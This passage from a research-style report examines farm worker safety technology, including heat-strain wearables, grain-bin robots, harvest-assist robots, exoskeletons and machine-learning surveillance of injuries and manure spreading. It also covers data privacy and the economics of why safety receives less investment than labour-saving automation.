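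| Device | Place in the hierarchy of controls | Stage | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-warning patch or watch | Supports work rules, such as rest breaks | Farm trials | Temperature estimates work for groups but not reliably for individuals |
| Grain-bin robot | Removes the hazard if nobody has to enter | Early sales | Sales figures and farmers' accounts |
| Tray-carrying robot | Engineering control | Field trials and early sales | Less walking and waiting, more fruit per hour |
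| Exoskeleton | Protective equipment | On sale for factories, trials on farms | Less muscle activity in short tests |

### How a sensor estimates body temperature

US farm workers died from heat at about 35 times the rate of other workers between 2000 and 2010, according to research cited in *Accuracy of an estimated core temperature algorithm for agricultural workers* (Egbert, Krenz and colleagues). The danger is a rise in core temperature, the temperature deep inside the body. The World Health Organization advises a limit of 38 °C during long work in the heat if nobody is monitoring the workers. Specialists often use 38.5 °C for people used to heat.

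Measuring core temperature accurately requires a probe inside the body or a swallowed capsule that transmits readings from the gut. Neither is practical for daily work, so wearable devices estimate core temperature from other signals, mainly heart rate. The heart beats faster during physical effort and when it has to send more blood to the skin for cooling.

A model developed by the US Army uses heart rate alone. It starts from a normal temperature, usually 37.1 °C, and updates the estimate every minute:

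new estimate = old estimate + k × (measured heart rate − heart rate expected at the old estimate)

The weight k is small, so a short burst of effort barely changes the estimate, but a heart rate that stays high pushes it up steadily. Researchers often combine temperature and heart rate into a strain index that runs from about 0 to 10:

strain = 5 × (T − T₀) ÷ (39.5 − T₀) + 5 × (H − H₀) ÷ (180 − H₀)

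T and H are the current core temperature and heart rate, and T₀ and H₀ are their values at rest. A worker whose temperature has risen from 37.1 to 38.5 °C and whose heart rate has doubled from 70 to 140 scores 6.1.

Emory University and Georgia Tech are developing the BioPatch, a chest patch for farm workers. It records heart rate, breathing, blood oxygen, skin temperature and movement, and sends the readings to the wearer's phone, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta researchers develop wearable sensor to help outdoor workers stay safe* (2025). The team wants a trained model to predict heat illness, dehydration and kidney injury and to warn the worker immediately (Georgia Tech, 2024). In August 2025, ABC7's *Wearable biopatch designed to help protect outdoor workers from heat-related illnesses* (2025) still described prediction as a future step.

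### False alarms and missed cases

Egbert and colleagues tested the Army model on 35 pear and apple pickers in Washington State in 2015. Each picker worked one shift with a heart-rate strap and a swallowed capsule. The model's estimates were 0.14 °C too high on average, but individual estimates typically ranged from 0.90 °C too high to 0.62 °C too low. That is a wide range when the gap between a normal working temperature and a dangerous one is about 1 °C.

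The model estimated that 12 of the 35 pickers exceeded 38.5 °C at some point, but the capsules recorded only six above that temperature, so at least half of the 12 were false alarms. The paper does not report how many of those six the model identified, but its error figures allow a rough estimate of the model's reliability. If the errors follow the same bell curve at every temperature, a single reading would miss about one in eight workers at 38.8 °C and wrongly flag about a third of those at 38.2 °C. Repeating the reading would correct only some of these errors, because the model was consistently wrong for some people. For five pickers, its estimates averaged at least 0.5 °C too high.

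A lower threshold would flag more workers but would be hard to use. The capsules recorded temperatures above 38 °C in 24 of the 35 pickers, so even a perfect sensor set to that limit would have triggered a stop alert for about two thirds of the crew.

The test may also have left out some of the people most at risk. The researchers excluded 11 of the original 46 pickers, mostly because of missing or implausible data. Chronic disease and blood-pressure medication were more common among those excluded. Some of those drugs slow the heart, which could make the model underestimate the wearer's temperature.

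*Validation of the ECTemp™ algorithm in construction workers*, a more recent paper, reports similar results from comparing a version of the Army model with swallowed capsules in 102 people. A smartwatch worked about as well as a chest strap, which makes the method cheaper and more comfortable. But the rank correlations imply that, given two moments in the same shift, the model could tell when the worker was hotter only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both papers describe the method as good enough for comparing groups of workers.

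A model that gives a range instead of a single number could make the uncertainty clearer. *Degrees of uncertainty* (Strickland, Ghisoni and colleagues, 2025) presents a deep-learning model of this kind for extreme environments. An alarm set to sound when the top of the range reached the limit would miss fewer people but give more false alarms.

### Whether warnings prevent illness

*Wearable device-based interventions in heat-exposed outdoor workers* (Friedrich, Schick and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies, five of them about farm workers, and found no measured reduction in heat illness. In one survey it cites, 84% of participants said they would change what they did at work after a heat warning. A Japanese prototype sent alerts to workers and their supervisors, and its developers considered it useful because nobody had heat stroke during the study. But heat stroke is rare enough that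 a small crew could easily have had no cases without the device.

A better trial would give every worker a sensor and a swallowed capsule but switch on the alarms for only half. If 17% of workers normally exceed 38.5 °C during a shift, as in Washington, about 240 workers in each group would be enough to show reliably whether alarms cut that share by half. The trial would still measure strain, not illness, but it would show whether people cool down after a warning.

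Ordinary fitness trackers also run into practical problems on farms. *Lessons Learned on the Use of Wearables in Tracking Health Indicators* (Wallace, Lordmendez and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 27 migrant farm workers in North Carolina wore Fitbits. The men found them light and easy to wear, but only two had a Google account they could use, the app was hard to switch to Spanish, and internet access in the camps was poor. They wore the devices for an average of 43 of the planned 90 days, partly because drought and floods shortened the season and employers sent workers home early. Researchers have also tried heat wearables with farmers in Kenya (Kwaro, Mendt and colleagues, 2025) and Taiwan (Lung, Hu and colleagues, 2026), so interest extends beyond rich countries with large farms.

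### Water, shade, rest and a gradual start

In a region of Nicaragua where a kidney disease linked to heat and heavy work has killed many cane cutters, a sugar mill lengthened rest breaks, started them earlier in the day, and added shade tents and water. Hansson, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Rest, shade, hydration and hygiene for the prevention of kidney injuries*, followed 1,044 workers there over four harvests as the mill made these changes. Among the men who cut burned cane, the hardest job, 21% had a kidney injury over the first harvest, 5% over the second, and 1% over the third and fourth.

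The study had no control group, and the first harvest was unusually bad because several mechanical harvesters broke down and supervisors neglected the existing breaks. The fall from 5% to 1% may therefore better reflect what the improved programme added. In hospital records, which also covered people who left the study, acute kidney injury fell by a smaller but still large amount, from 20 cases per 1,000 worker-months to eight. Temperatures were similarly high in all four harvests, so cooler weather does not explain the improvement.

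Making the breaks compulsory probably mattered a lot, because the mill paid cutters by the amount they cut. The Washington pickers had the same incentive to keep working. All of them earned piece rates, and most took a single break of about 20 minutes in a shift of nearly seven hours. Roxana Chicas, the Emory nurse scientist who leads the BioPatch project, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that workers often "feel like they have to power through". A compulsory break stops the whole crew, so individual workers don't have to decide whether to rest, as they would with an alarm.

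California has required employers to give outdoor workers water, shade and rest since 2005. *California's Heat Standard And Heat-Related Deaths Among Outdoor Workers* (2025) compared the state with its neighbours from 1999 to 2020. Heat deaths among outdoor workers were an estimated 33% lower in 2010–2014, when the state began actively enforcing the rule, and 51% lower after it tightened the rule in 2015 (Safety+Health's *California heat standard revisions and enforcement prevented deaths*). Another study, of workers' compensation claims, found fewer injuries on hot days in jobs such as farming and construction (Insurance Journal's *Study Shows California Heat Standard Reduced Work Injuries on Hot Days*, 2025).

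These studies cover all outdoor workers, not just farm workers, and another change unique to California could explain part of the effect. Other research, cited by Egbert and colleagues, suggests that farm workers' risk of heat illness still rises in hot weather even where employers follow the rule. Even so, deaths fell most clearly some time after the rule was introduced, once inspectors enforced it, which suggests that enforcement mattered.

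New workers also need a gradual start, because the body takes one to two weeks of daily exposure to adapt to heat and loses the adaptation after about a month away. *Heat-Related Illnesses Among U.S. Agricultural Workers from 2016 to 2024* (Benny, Hanschu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Californian investigations in 2005, 46% of heat illness cases occurred on the person's first day in the job and 80% within the first four days. An employer can identify these workers by start date alone and give them shorter shifts. A sensor could then help find those who overheat despite the shorter shifts.

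### How grain buries people

When grain drains through an opening in the floor of a storage bin, a funnel forms in the surface above the opening. Anyone standing there sinks with the grain, and once it covers their legs, its weight and friction hold them too firmly to pull free. Johnson (2024) writes in *'No Boots in the Grain'* that flowing grain can trap a person in less than five seconds and bury them in less than a minute. Spoiled grain can also form a crust over a hollow and give way when someone walks on it, or form a steep wall and collapse on someone digging at its base.

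Farmers often enter grain bins because damp grain has clumped and stopped flowing. Giant FM's *Increase in fatalities and injuries from ag confined spaces* quotes Purdue University specialist Sheldon as saying that many entrapments happen when someone enters to break up spoiled grain. He advises farmers to keep the grain in good condition so that nobody has a reason to enter. Like the robot, this removes the hazard, but it requires no new machine.

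### The Grain Weevil

The Grain Weevil is a small robot from Nebraska that drives across the grain on augers (rotating screws) instead of wheels. The augers break up the crust and level the surface. A lift puts the robot into the bin, and the farmer steers it by remote control from outside while watching through a camera (Reiners, 2025, *2025 Fall Farm Outlook*). The company plans to make later versions more autonomous, but the protection comes from the remote control and does not depend on machine learning.

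The maker of the Grain Weevil, a grain bin robot, planned its first deliveries for September 2025 (Silicon Prairie News' *Grain Weevil’s grain bin safety and management robot one step closer*, 2025). It has since sold more than 100 of the robots, according to AgWeb's *The Grain Weevil Robot Takes On One Of Farming’s Most Dangerous Jobs*. Zach Hunnicutt, a Nebraska farmer, told AgWeb that staying out of the grain was "a huge improvement in safety". Grain can't bury someone who stays out of the bin, but nobody has published how often owners still go in, for example to retrieve a stuck robot.

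Purdue has the best national record of grain entrapments. Cheng, Field and colleagues (2026), in *2025 Summary of U.S. Agricultural Confined Space-related Injuries and Fatalities*, counted 21 entrapments in 2025, down from 34 in 2024. Six of the 21 were fatal. They estimate that their methods miss about 30% of cases, partly because most farms don't have to report them.

The drop in 2025 is almost no evidence of the robot's effect. Entrapments rose from 29 in 2021 to 42 in 2022 (Purdue University's *2022 Summary Of U.S. Agricultural Confined Space-Related Injuries And Fatalities*) and fell to 27 in 2023 (Cheng, Field and colleagues, 2024), all before the robot went on sale. The five-year average is 30.6 a year, or about 44 after allowing for missed cases. If only 100,000 American farms had grain bins, and 100 robots prevented every entrapment on 100 of them, the robots would prevent about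 one entrapment every 23 years. Records of how often people enter their bins before and after buying a robot would provide useful evidence much sooner.

The robot also addresses fewer deaths than its publicity implies. Johnson, the maker's safety engineer, wrote that grain kills 23 farm workers a year, but Purdue recorded 14 deaths from grain entrapment in 2024 and six in 2025. AgWeb's figure of 22 deaths in "confined spaces such as grain bins" covers all confined spaces and includes ten deaths in manure pits or lagoons. Six of those ten people died in one accident in Colorado, five of them while trying to rescue the first.

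Sending a battery-powered machine into a dusty bin creates a new danger because a spark can ignite the dust. Seven grain dust explosions killed four people in the United States in 2025. Johnson wrote in 2024 that this hazard outweighed all the robot's other hazards and that the company was still seeking certification for use in explosive dust. Existing standards were written for fixed, wired equipment, so there was no established way to certify a mobile robot. A buyer should check whether the machine has that certification.

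### Robots that carry trays

Strawberry pickers fill a tray, carry it to the end of the row, and walk back with an empty one. At the University of California, Davis, Chen Peng, Stavros Vougioukas and colleagues built robots to carry the trays. Sensors on each picker's cart weigh the tray as it fills, and software predicts when and where it will be full so that a robot can arrive in time. The Burro, a robot cart used mainly in table grapes, works more simply by following a worker or repeating a route.

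In a commercial strawberry field with one robot for every three pickers, pickers spent 60% less time not picking, and harvesting efficiency rose by about 10%. Anastasiou, Ntakos and colleagues, in *Applications of Robotics and Extended Reality in Agriculture*, cite the same figures, along with an increase of up to 50% in grape harvesting with another robot. These figures measure output and don't show whether pickers had less back pain or fewer injuries.

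If 10% higher efficiency means 10% more fruit per hour, the pickers had been spending about 15% of their time walking and waiting, or 73 minutes of an eight-hour day. With the robots, they could pick the same amount and leave 44 minutes early. If they stayed for the full eight hours, they would walk and carry less but spend about 41 more minutes picking strawberries in the stooped posture that hurts their backs. They could also get hotter, because they would have fewer pauses to cool down.

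Pay determines which of these happens. Under a piece rate, a picker who works the full day earns 10% more, and many would choose to do so. But if the grower then cut the rate by 9%, the picker would have to do the extra stooping just to earn the same as before. A grower could instead turn 20 of the saved minutes into paid rest and still harvest more fruit than without the robot. No trial has yet compared these arrangements, although one could easily do so by varying pay and breaks between crews that use the same robots.

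Robotic platforms that replace ladders offer a clearer safety gain and can also raise output. *REDECA* cites a trial in which people working with a robot trimmed trees more than twice as fast as people on ladders.

### Exoskeletons

An exoskeleton is a frame worn on the body that does some of the muscles' work. Most of those tested for farm work are passive, with springs or elastic bands and no motor. When the wearer bends, a back-support exoskeleton stores energy in the springs and releases it as the wearer straightens up. Powered versions have motors, and their software has to recognise a movement quickly enough to help with it.

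Ornwipa Thamsuwan, Catherine Trask and colleagues tested a passive back exoskeleton on Canadian farmers and reported in 2020 that it could reduce lower-back muscle activity during farm tasks. This is promising, but it doesn't show that farmers given the device would have fewer back injuries over a whole season. They might lift heavier loads because lifting feels easier, or stop wearing the device after a week.

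Factories have used exoskeletons for longer than farms have. Sunwook Kim, Maury Nussbaum and Marty Smets followed car assembly workers who used arm-support exoskeletons for 18 months. The workers reported no significant change in discomfort, although they seemed to need fewer medical visits than a comparison group. Farm work is harder on the equipment and the wearer. Straps trap heat in summer and could catch on moving machinery, and an exoskeleton gives less help to a picker who climbs, kneels and twists than to someone who repeats one movement at a bench.

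An exoskeleton is protective equipment, so it leaves the load itself unchanged. A lighter tray or a raised growing bed helps everyone who does the job, including people an exoskeleton doesn't fit. The simplest designs, such as the cherry picker's harness that Barrera made, may still be worth trying because they cost little.

### Who sees the data

A heat sensor records minute by minute how hard someone is working and can reveal an illness the wearer has never mentioned. An employer could use those records to press slower workers or avoid rehiring people who set off the alarm. In one study of seasonal Hispanic farm workers cited by Friedrich and colleagues, fear of not being rehired was the main reason for not reporting symptoms of heat illness.

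In North Carolina, 11 of Wallace's 27 participants worried at first that the Fitbits would track them. All of them accepted the devices after the researchers explained that they would not collect location data. This shows that a clear limit on data collection can win people's trust, but the explanation came from a university and a community group that had worked with farm workers for over a decade. The men might have responded differently if their employer had handed out the Fitbits.

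Friedrich and colleagues report that workers are more willing to keep using sensors if they can decide who sees the data. The simplest safeguard is to keep the readings on the worker's own phone and give the employer only crew-level figures, such as how many alarms sounded before noon. The employer can still see from those figures that a crew needs earlier breaks. Crew-level figures also suit the models, which are more accurate for groups than for individuals.

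Complete privacy would be dangerous in an emergency, because severe heat illness causes confusion and the wearer may ignore the alarm. The device could send a supervisor or co-worker a request to check on the wearer without sharing the heart-rate history. Workers would also need a written guarantee that they will get paid rest after an alarm and that it can't be held against them. Otherwise, workers paid by the piece would lose money if they stopped for a false alarm.

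## Machine learning for finding injuries, exposures and polluters

Public agencies and researchers can use machine learning to find farm injuries and pollution that official records miss. In Maine and New Hampshire, software that sorts ambulance records cut the reading needed to find farm injuries by about 70%. In Wisconsin, researchers used a model that searches satellite pictures for manure on snow to estimate that large livestock farms spread manure about 950 times during two months when state rules mostly forbid it. Both systems raise many false alarms, so people have to check the results, and the systems prevent harm only if someone acts on what they find.

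### Why official counts miss most farm injuries

The main American count of non-fatal injuries comes from a yearly survey of about 200,000 employers. The survey excludes the self-employed and workers on farms with ten or fewer employees, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, so it can miss everyone who works on a family farm.

Leigh, Du and McCurdy (2014), in *An estimate of the U.S. government's undercount of nonfatal occupational injuries*, estimated how many farm injuries and illnesses the survey missed in 2011. They started with the survey's total and scaled it up for each missing group in turn.

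| Step | Running total of cases |
|---|---|
| Employer survey | 32,100 |
| Add workers on small farms | 42,770 |
| Add employees missing from employment records | 49,900 |
| Add farmers and their families | 86,062 |
| Add cases that workers or employers did not report | 143,436 |

By this estimate, the survey missed 78% of cases. The last step adds the most and has the weakest support, because it applies a 40% under-reporting rate that earlier researchers had assumed for work in general. Without that step, the survey would still have missed 63%. Varying the assumptions gave a range of 61.5% to 88.3%.

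Fear is one reason workers don't report problems. About half of hired crop workers were undocumented when Leigh and colleagues wrote, and an undocumented worker who complains may risk deportation as well as losing the job. The Los Angeles Times article *Immigration crackdown could deter workers from reporting hazards, advocates warn* (2025) cites an analysis of US counties that took part in an earlier immigration enforcement programme. The analysis found that complaints to safety regulators fell substantially at workplaces with Hispanic workers, while injuries rose. It was not specific to farms, but it shows that a drop in complaints can be a bad sign.

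Other countries have similar gaps. South Korea has relied mostly on insurance claims, which leave out self-employed farmers, according to *Estimated rate of agricultural injury*. *Undereporting of acute pesticide poisoning in Tanzania* reports that researchers interviewed farmers who had been poisoned by pesticides at work, then looked for them in the records of local health facilities and could trace only five of 112 cases. Most of the poisonings were mild, and 89 of the farmers had never sought care. Even software that searched the records perfectly would have missed those farmers, so counting pesticide illness there still requires asking farmers directly.

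### Sorting ambulance records

Ambulance crews write a short account of each call, whether the patient is an employee, a farm owner or a child. Scott, Hirabayashi and colleagues (2021), in *The development of a machine learning algorithm to identify occupational injuries*, trained a classifier to pick out the farm injuries. They started with more than 50,000 records from Maine and New Hampshire that people had already labelled. Each contained at least one keyword from a list that included "tractor", "silo" and "cow".

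The classifier uses naive Bayes, which learns how much more often each word or other detail appears in farm injuries than in the remaining records. "Cow" was about 38 times as common in farm injuries, and "hay" about 26 times. If 1.6% of records describe farm injuries, the word "cow" multiplies the odds that a record describes one by 38, which raises the probability to about 38%. Adding "hay" multiplies the odds by another 26 and raises the probability to 94%. The method is "naive" because it treats the two words as independent evidence, even though a barn with cows usually has hay too.

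Recall is the share of real cases that a system finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are real. Scott and colleagues wanted a recall of 90%, so they set a very low threshold for alerts. In tests on labelled records, the precision was 10.6%. They then ran the classifier on newer records, up to 2016. It flagged 29,099 of the 95,545 that contained a keyword, and readers judged 922 of these to be definite or suspected farm injuries, a precision of 3.2%.

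That is still useful, because a reader can dismiss a false alert in a few minutes. The first round of reading needed the equivalent of 1.7 full-time staff, while reading every record with a keyword would have needed 5.6. Recall on the newer records is unknown and would be laborious to measure. If it was 90%, only about 100 of the 66,446 rejected records were farm injuries, and a random sample of 5,000 would contain about eight of them.

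The classifier also worked less well in a state it had not trained on. To find 90% of the cases there, it wrongly flagged about 45% of the records that were not farm injuries, compared with 13–21% when it was tested on a different year from the two states it had trained on. No version of it can find people who drove themselves to hospital. Hospital records could fill some of that gap, but hospitals code the causes of injuries differently from labour statisticians. *Using hospitalization data for injury surveillance in agriculture, forestry and fishing* sets out a way to translate between the two systems.

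In *Farming Becomes More Precarious With Age*, Jones, Scott and colleagues (2026) later used the ambulance method to look for trends. They found 1,604 farm injuries in Maine between 2008 and early 2023. The typical monthly rate rose from 2.9 per 10,000 people at risk in 2012–2016 to 4.8 in 2019–2022, although the total number of ambulance calls barely changed. The researchers suggest that a shrinking and ageing workforce was taking on more strenuous work.

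Part of the rise may come from how injuries were recorded and classified. There are no figures for 2017, and the team dropped 2018 because of conflicts in the coding. Between 2012–2016 and 2019–2022, the yearly number of confirmed farm injuries rose by 38%, while injuries that the coders only suspected were farm-related rose by 80%. Changes in how crews wrote their accounts or how readers judged them could explain some of that difference. But confirmed cases rose while the farm population fell, so the increase is probably partly real.

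### Language models and news reports

AgInjuryNews is an online database of farm accidents in the United States and Canada, which its staff and volunteers compile mostly from news reports. In *Large Language Models for Agricultural Injury Surveillance* (2025), Muller, Petti and colleagues tested whether language models could fill in the entries. They gave 264 articles to two OpenAI models and to a small version of Meta's Llama 2 that they had trained on 5,000 earlier entries. Llama 2 and the better OpenAI model, GPT-4o, each matched the human reviewers about 90% of the time.

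The errors were worse than that average suggests. Llama 2 never identified a victim as a child, although children made up 17% of the victims. GPT-4o added 28 non-existent victims to an accident that had 11. The models also had to assign each accident a standard code, whose first digit gives the general type of event. Llama 2 got that digit right 48% of the time and the OpenAI models no more than 19%, partly because all three tended to class accidents with farm machinery as transport accidents. These models are now several generations old, and newer ones would probably do better, especially if given the list of codes, which Muller and colleagues did not provide.

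A better model can't correct for what journalists choose to cover. Benny and colleagues found only 14 heat incidents in AgInjuryNews from 2016 to 2024, and all those involving a farmer or farm worker were fatal, so the database is nearly useless for counting nonfatal heat illness.

### What an incident record for farm robots would need

Better text classification won't show whether driverless machines are safe if nobody recorded that a machine was driverless. Sullivan, Aby and Weichelt, in *Analysis of Injuries Caused by Machines in Agriculture*, note that even the national census of workplace deaths often lacks the machine-specific detail needed for prevention. *Occupational Safety Research Needs in the Field of Robotics and Autonomous Machines* calls for a comprehensive system that tracks both people's exposure to these machines and the resulting harm.

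A useful record of an accident or near miss would include the machine's model and software version, the task, and whether the machine was driving itself at the time. It would also include what the person hurt or nearly hurt was doing, whether the sensors detected them, and whether anyone had switched off a safety feature.

The record also needs to include hours of use. Suppose one fleet injures four people in 200,000 hours and another injures two people in 20,000 hours. The second fleet has half as many injuries but five times the rate, at 10 per 100,000 hours compared with two. But if the fleets were equally safe, the second would still have two or more of the six injuries by chance about one time in ten. Pooling records from several manufacturers, as Shutske suggests, would help settle such cases sooner.

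Machine-hours and worker-hours have to be recorded separately. If one person supervises four tractors, 100,000 machine-hours may involve only 25,000 hours of human work, so a rate per machine-hour can't be compared directly with the official rate per worker. The record should also show how many of the machine-hours were near people.

Careful record-keeping could also make robots look more dangerous than they are. If a manufacturer recorded every injury while ordinary farms failed to report 40% of theirs, a robot exactly as safe as ordinary work would appear 67% more dangerous. A fair comparison would count injuries the same way for both, for example by adding a "driverless" box to the forms that ambulance crews and employers already fill in.

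### Finding livestock farms from the air

American regulators don't have a complete list of the country's large livestock farms, known as concentrated animal feeding operations. Many of these farms need a permit under the Clean Water Act, but an agency can't check the permit of a farm it doesn't know about.

In 2019 Cassandra Handan-Nader and Daniel Ho of Stanford University retrained an image-recognition model to find large poultry farms in aerial pictures of North Carolina. Poultry barns are long and narrow and often stand in parallel rows, which makes them fairly easy to recognise from above. The model found 15% more farms than environmental groups had found by searching by eye. The researchers estimated that it could help locate 95% of the large farms with less than a tenth of the work of a full manual search.

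*Mapping industrial poultry operations at scale with deep learning and aerial imagery* (2021) extends the idea to the whole country, and *Enhancing Environmental Enforcement with Near Real-Time Monitoring* (2021) extends it to farms that add new buildings. *CAFOSat* (2026) provides training pictures labeled with the number of barns and manure ponds, which could help an agency estimate a farm's size. According to the paper, existing lists often omit small farms and those without permits. A model trained on such a list can learn to miss the farms that regulators most need to find, because pictures of them are wrongly labeled as empty land.

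### Manure on snow

A map of farms doesn't show which ones pollute. In *Detecting Environmental Violations with Satellite Imagery in Near Real Time* (2022), Chugg, Rothbacher and colleagues looked for manure being spread in winter. Frozen ground can't absorb manure and no crop is growing to use the nutrients, so rain and melting snow can wash the manure into streams. In February and March, Wisconsin generally bans farms from spreading liquid manure, and from spreading solid manure on frozen or snow-covered fields.

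The researchers collected 57,697 satellite pictures of 330 large Wisconsin farms over three winters. Each pixel was three metres across, small enough to show the dark streaks that a tractor-drawn spreader leaves on snow. Students and staff drew boxes around 1,813 patches of manure, and a standard object-detection model learned to do the same. On a scale that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.94 at deciding whether a picture contained fresh manure but only 0.63 at grouping the pictures into separate spreading events. It also mistook a hedge and a manure lagoon for freshly spread manure.

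To estimate the number of events in February and March 2022, the team checked samples of the model's results by eye. They found that 61% of detections in the highest confidence band were new, real events. The share was 20% in the lowest band and 4% among samples in which the model had detected nothing. Scaling up from these shares, the team estimated that there were 951 events, or about 16 a day.

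The estimate is rough. The researchers' range of 700 to 1,203 has only a 68% chance of containing the true number, and the more usual 95% range would be about 460 to 1,440. Some of the total is also based on about five events that the model missed in the 120 samples. The estimate leaves out any manure that went further than 500 metres from a farm, because the team searched only within that distance.

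Not all of these events broke the law. Farms can get emergency permission to spread, and the state could not supply a full list of those permissions because it did not keep them in a database. But the farms' reports were clearly incomplete. The team checked a sample of more than 30 events and found public reports from the farms for only 13, and only four of those reports mentioned the spreading.

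### Why an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time

When violations are rare, even a small error rate can produce more false alerts than real ones. Suppose an agency checks 10,000 pictures, of which 100 show a violation. If its detector finds 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the other pictures, it will produce 90 real alerts and 495 false ones.

Real alerts: 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.90 = 90

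False alerts: 10,000 × 0.99 × 0.05 = 495

Only 90 of the 585 alerts, or 15%, are real. If violations appeared in 10% of the pictures, the same detector would give 900 real alerts and 450 false ones, so two thirds would be real. The agency can therefore raise the share of real alerts without a better model by searching at the times and places where violations are most common.

A second picture a week later would remove some false alerts, such as those from passing shadows, but hedges would still be mistaken for manure. If a person checks each picture before anyone drives to the farm, a false alert takes a few minutes to dismiss, as it does with ambulance records, instead of wasting an inspector's day and losing a farmer's goodwill.

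### Privacy, blind spots and too few inspectors

Many farmers live where they work, so images of the farm also show their homes. American law gives them limited protection from aerial inspection. In 1986 the Supreme Court allowed the EPA to photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant. Courts give open fields little privacy, though they protect the area around a house. Images with three-metre pixels are too coarse to show a person.

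Publishing the results is a bigger privacy risk than taking the pictures. In 2013 the EPA gave environmental groups the names, addresses and phone numbers of livestock farmers, and in 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that this invaded their privacy. An agency could keep unconfirmed alerts to itself and publish only county totals and proven violations. Injury records need stricter protection because they contain dates of birth and medical details. Muller and colleagues point out that data is more secure when a model runs on an organisation's own computers than on a cloud service. For undocumented workers, it also matters whether immigration authorities can obtain the records.

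Errors may also affect some farms more than others. The Wisconsin model learned to recognise the marks of tractor-drawn spreaders, so it may miss manure that a farm sprays from a hose or injects into the soil. A farmer who knew about the 500-metre limit could spread just beyond it. Regulators who rely only on the model would punish the farms that are easiest to detect, which may not be the ones that pollute most.

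The first group to act on the Wisconsin alerts was the Environmental Law and Policy Center, a campaigning organisation that worked with the researchers. It used the system to investigate several possible cases at the end of the 2021–22 winter and planned weekly visits by volunteers for the next winter. There is little public evidence that American agencies have since used such models in routine manure inspections. European governments have gone further with satellites, but mainly to check subsidy claims. Since 2023, EU countries have had to run a monitoring system that uses satellite images to check, for example, whether a farmer who claims a payment has mown a meadow.

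Staffing limits how many alerts an agency can act on. Under the Clean Water Act, inspectors should visit major facilities every two years and minor ones every five, but Chugg and colleagues report that many facilities never get a visit. Worker safety agencies are short of inspectors too. The Los Angeles Times cites a trade union estimate that California's inspectors would need more than 200 years to reach every workplace in the state.

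With so few inspectors, the model may be most useful for finding the worst offenders. One Wisconsin farm spread manure 42 times in the winter of 2019, when the average was about five. Chugg and colleagues suggest that such a farm may need more storage, more land or fewer animals. A permit that required one of these would address the cause, whereas a fine for each spreading would still leave the farm without enough room for its manure in winter.

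## Why safety and pollution remain secondary aims in farm technology

Farms buy machines mainly to save labour, and investors back companies that can show a return. Pollution gets some attention because herbicide and fertiliser cost the farmer money. Safety gets less because the injured person bears much of the cost of an injury. A labour-saving machine can pay for itself in little more than a year, while a device that only prevents injuries can lose the farm money even when its benefits to society exceed its price. Laws and public money could correct this, and have done so most clearly with roll bars.

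### What makers, buyers and investors say they want

Eric Hansotia, head of the tractor maker AGCO, said every automated feature his company adds is "purely based on farmer economic improvement", according to Agri-Pulse's *How technology can help solve agriculture's labor woes*. Paul Mikesell of Carbon Robotics sells laser weeders on similar grounds. He told Agri-Pulse that they cut weed control costs by up to 80% and pay for themselves in one to three years.

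Zachariah Rutledge of Michigan State University surveyed 1,300 farmers and found that two thirds had adopted labour-saving technology because of rising wages and a shortage of workers. Western Growers' *Growers Spend $500,000 Per Year on Automation* (2023) also attributes its members' spending to the labour shortage. But questions about labour-saving machines can't show how many farmers bought something else to protect their workers. A survey of vegetable growers by the universities of California and Arizona has the same limit because it defines automated technologies as devices that work "with limited use of hand labor", according to UC ANR's *Assessing Use of Automated (Mechanized) Technologies in Vegetable Crops*.

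Low crop prices and high costs leave farmers little to spend on aims other than profit. McKinsey's survey report *Global Farmer Insights* describes farmers who are saving cash, delaying purchases and insisting on a clear near-term return from any investment.

Investors, too, favoured companies with a clear path to revenue in 2025, when companies developing technology for farms, food production and biological systems raised $9 billion worldwide, according to AgFunder's *Global AgriFoodTech Investment Report 2026* (2026). PitchBook's *Q2 2026 Agtech Report* (2026) found that corporate investors, including Bayer and Corteva, set the terms of the largest deals that quarter and favoured technology that suits established companies. Both companies sell pesticides, so they have more to gain from a machine that applies herbicide precisely than from one that makes it unnecessary.

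Investors will fund pollution reduction when it also saves money, as they did with Ecorobotix, the Swiss maker of a very precise sprayer. The company raised $105 million in October 2025, according to CropLife's *2025 AgTech Venture Capital Investment and Exit Round Up*. No safety device described so far has attracted a comparable sum.

Public research funding is split more evenly between automation and safety. The US Department of Agriculture put $287.7 million into 213 projects to automate fruit, vegetable and nursery crops between 2008 and 2018, according to *Balancing the Scales* in Choices. That is about $26 million a year, slightly less than the $30 million Congress gave the country's farm-safety centres for 2026. The comparison is loose because the centres' money must cover every hazard in farming, forestry and fishing.

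Grants to address new hazards can be very small. *Grants available for child agricultural safety, health projects* (Guza, 2026) describes a programme for emerging safety problems that offers up to $45,000 for a research study and $17,000 for outreach. The average grower in the Western Growers survey spends 11 times that research maximum on automation every year. Scientists have had similar priorities. The articles that Lincoln and Elliott and their colleagues reviewed dealt mainly with the technology and how much it could raise productivity.

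### Who pays when someone gets hurt

An injury costs a farmer an average of $15,000 in medical bills and lost work time, according to Risto Rautiainen of the University of Nebraska, whose research appears in KBIA's *Federal cuts gut regional centers working to reduce farm injuries and deaths* (2025). He puts the national loss at $11.3 billion a year. Dividing that total by the average cost gives about 750,000 injuries a year, five times the estimate by Leigh and colleagues for 2011, so either the total includes other costs or the number of injuries is very uncertain.

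When an employee is injured, the farm pays only part of the cost. Insurance may cover medical bills and some lost wages, but many US states let some farms go without it. The worker bears the pain and often the loss of future earnings. The farm may pay nothing for an illness that appears 20 years after exposure to pesticide, or for nitrate in a neighbour's well.

The effect on a purchase depends on what the machine does. Jim Saunders, who runs a nursery and fruit farm in Virginia, pays $30,000 for a machine that prunes boxwood about three times as fast as hand shears. Suppose it lasts five years, costs $2,000 a year to maintain, and cuts pruning from 1,500 hours a year to 500. If an hour of labour costs $25, including housing and transport, the machine saves $25,000 a year in labour and costs $8,000 a year.

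Suppose the farm could also buy a $5,000 safety system with sensors that stop a machine when someone comes close. It too lasts five years, and it halves injuries among four full-time workers. The table uses the official rate of 4.6 injuries per 100 full-time workers a year and Rautiainen's figure of $15,000 per injury.

| Per year | Pruning machine | Safety system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $8,000 | $1,000 |
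| Wages saved | $25,000 | $0 |
| Injury costs avoided, whoever pays them | $345 | $1,380 |
| Farm's gain if it bears a third of injury costs | $17,115 | −$540 |
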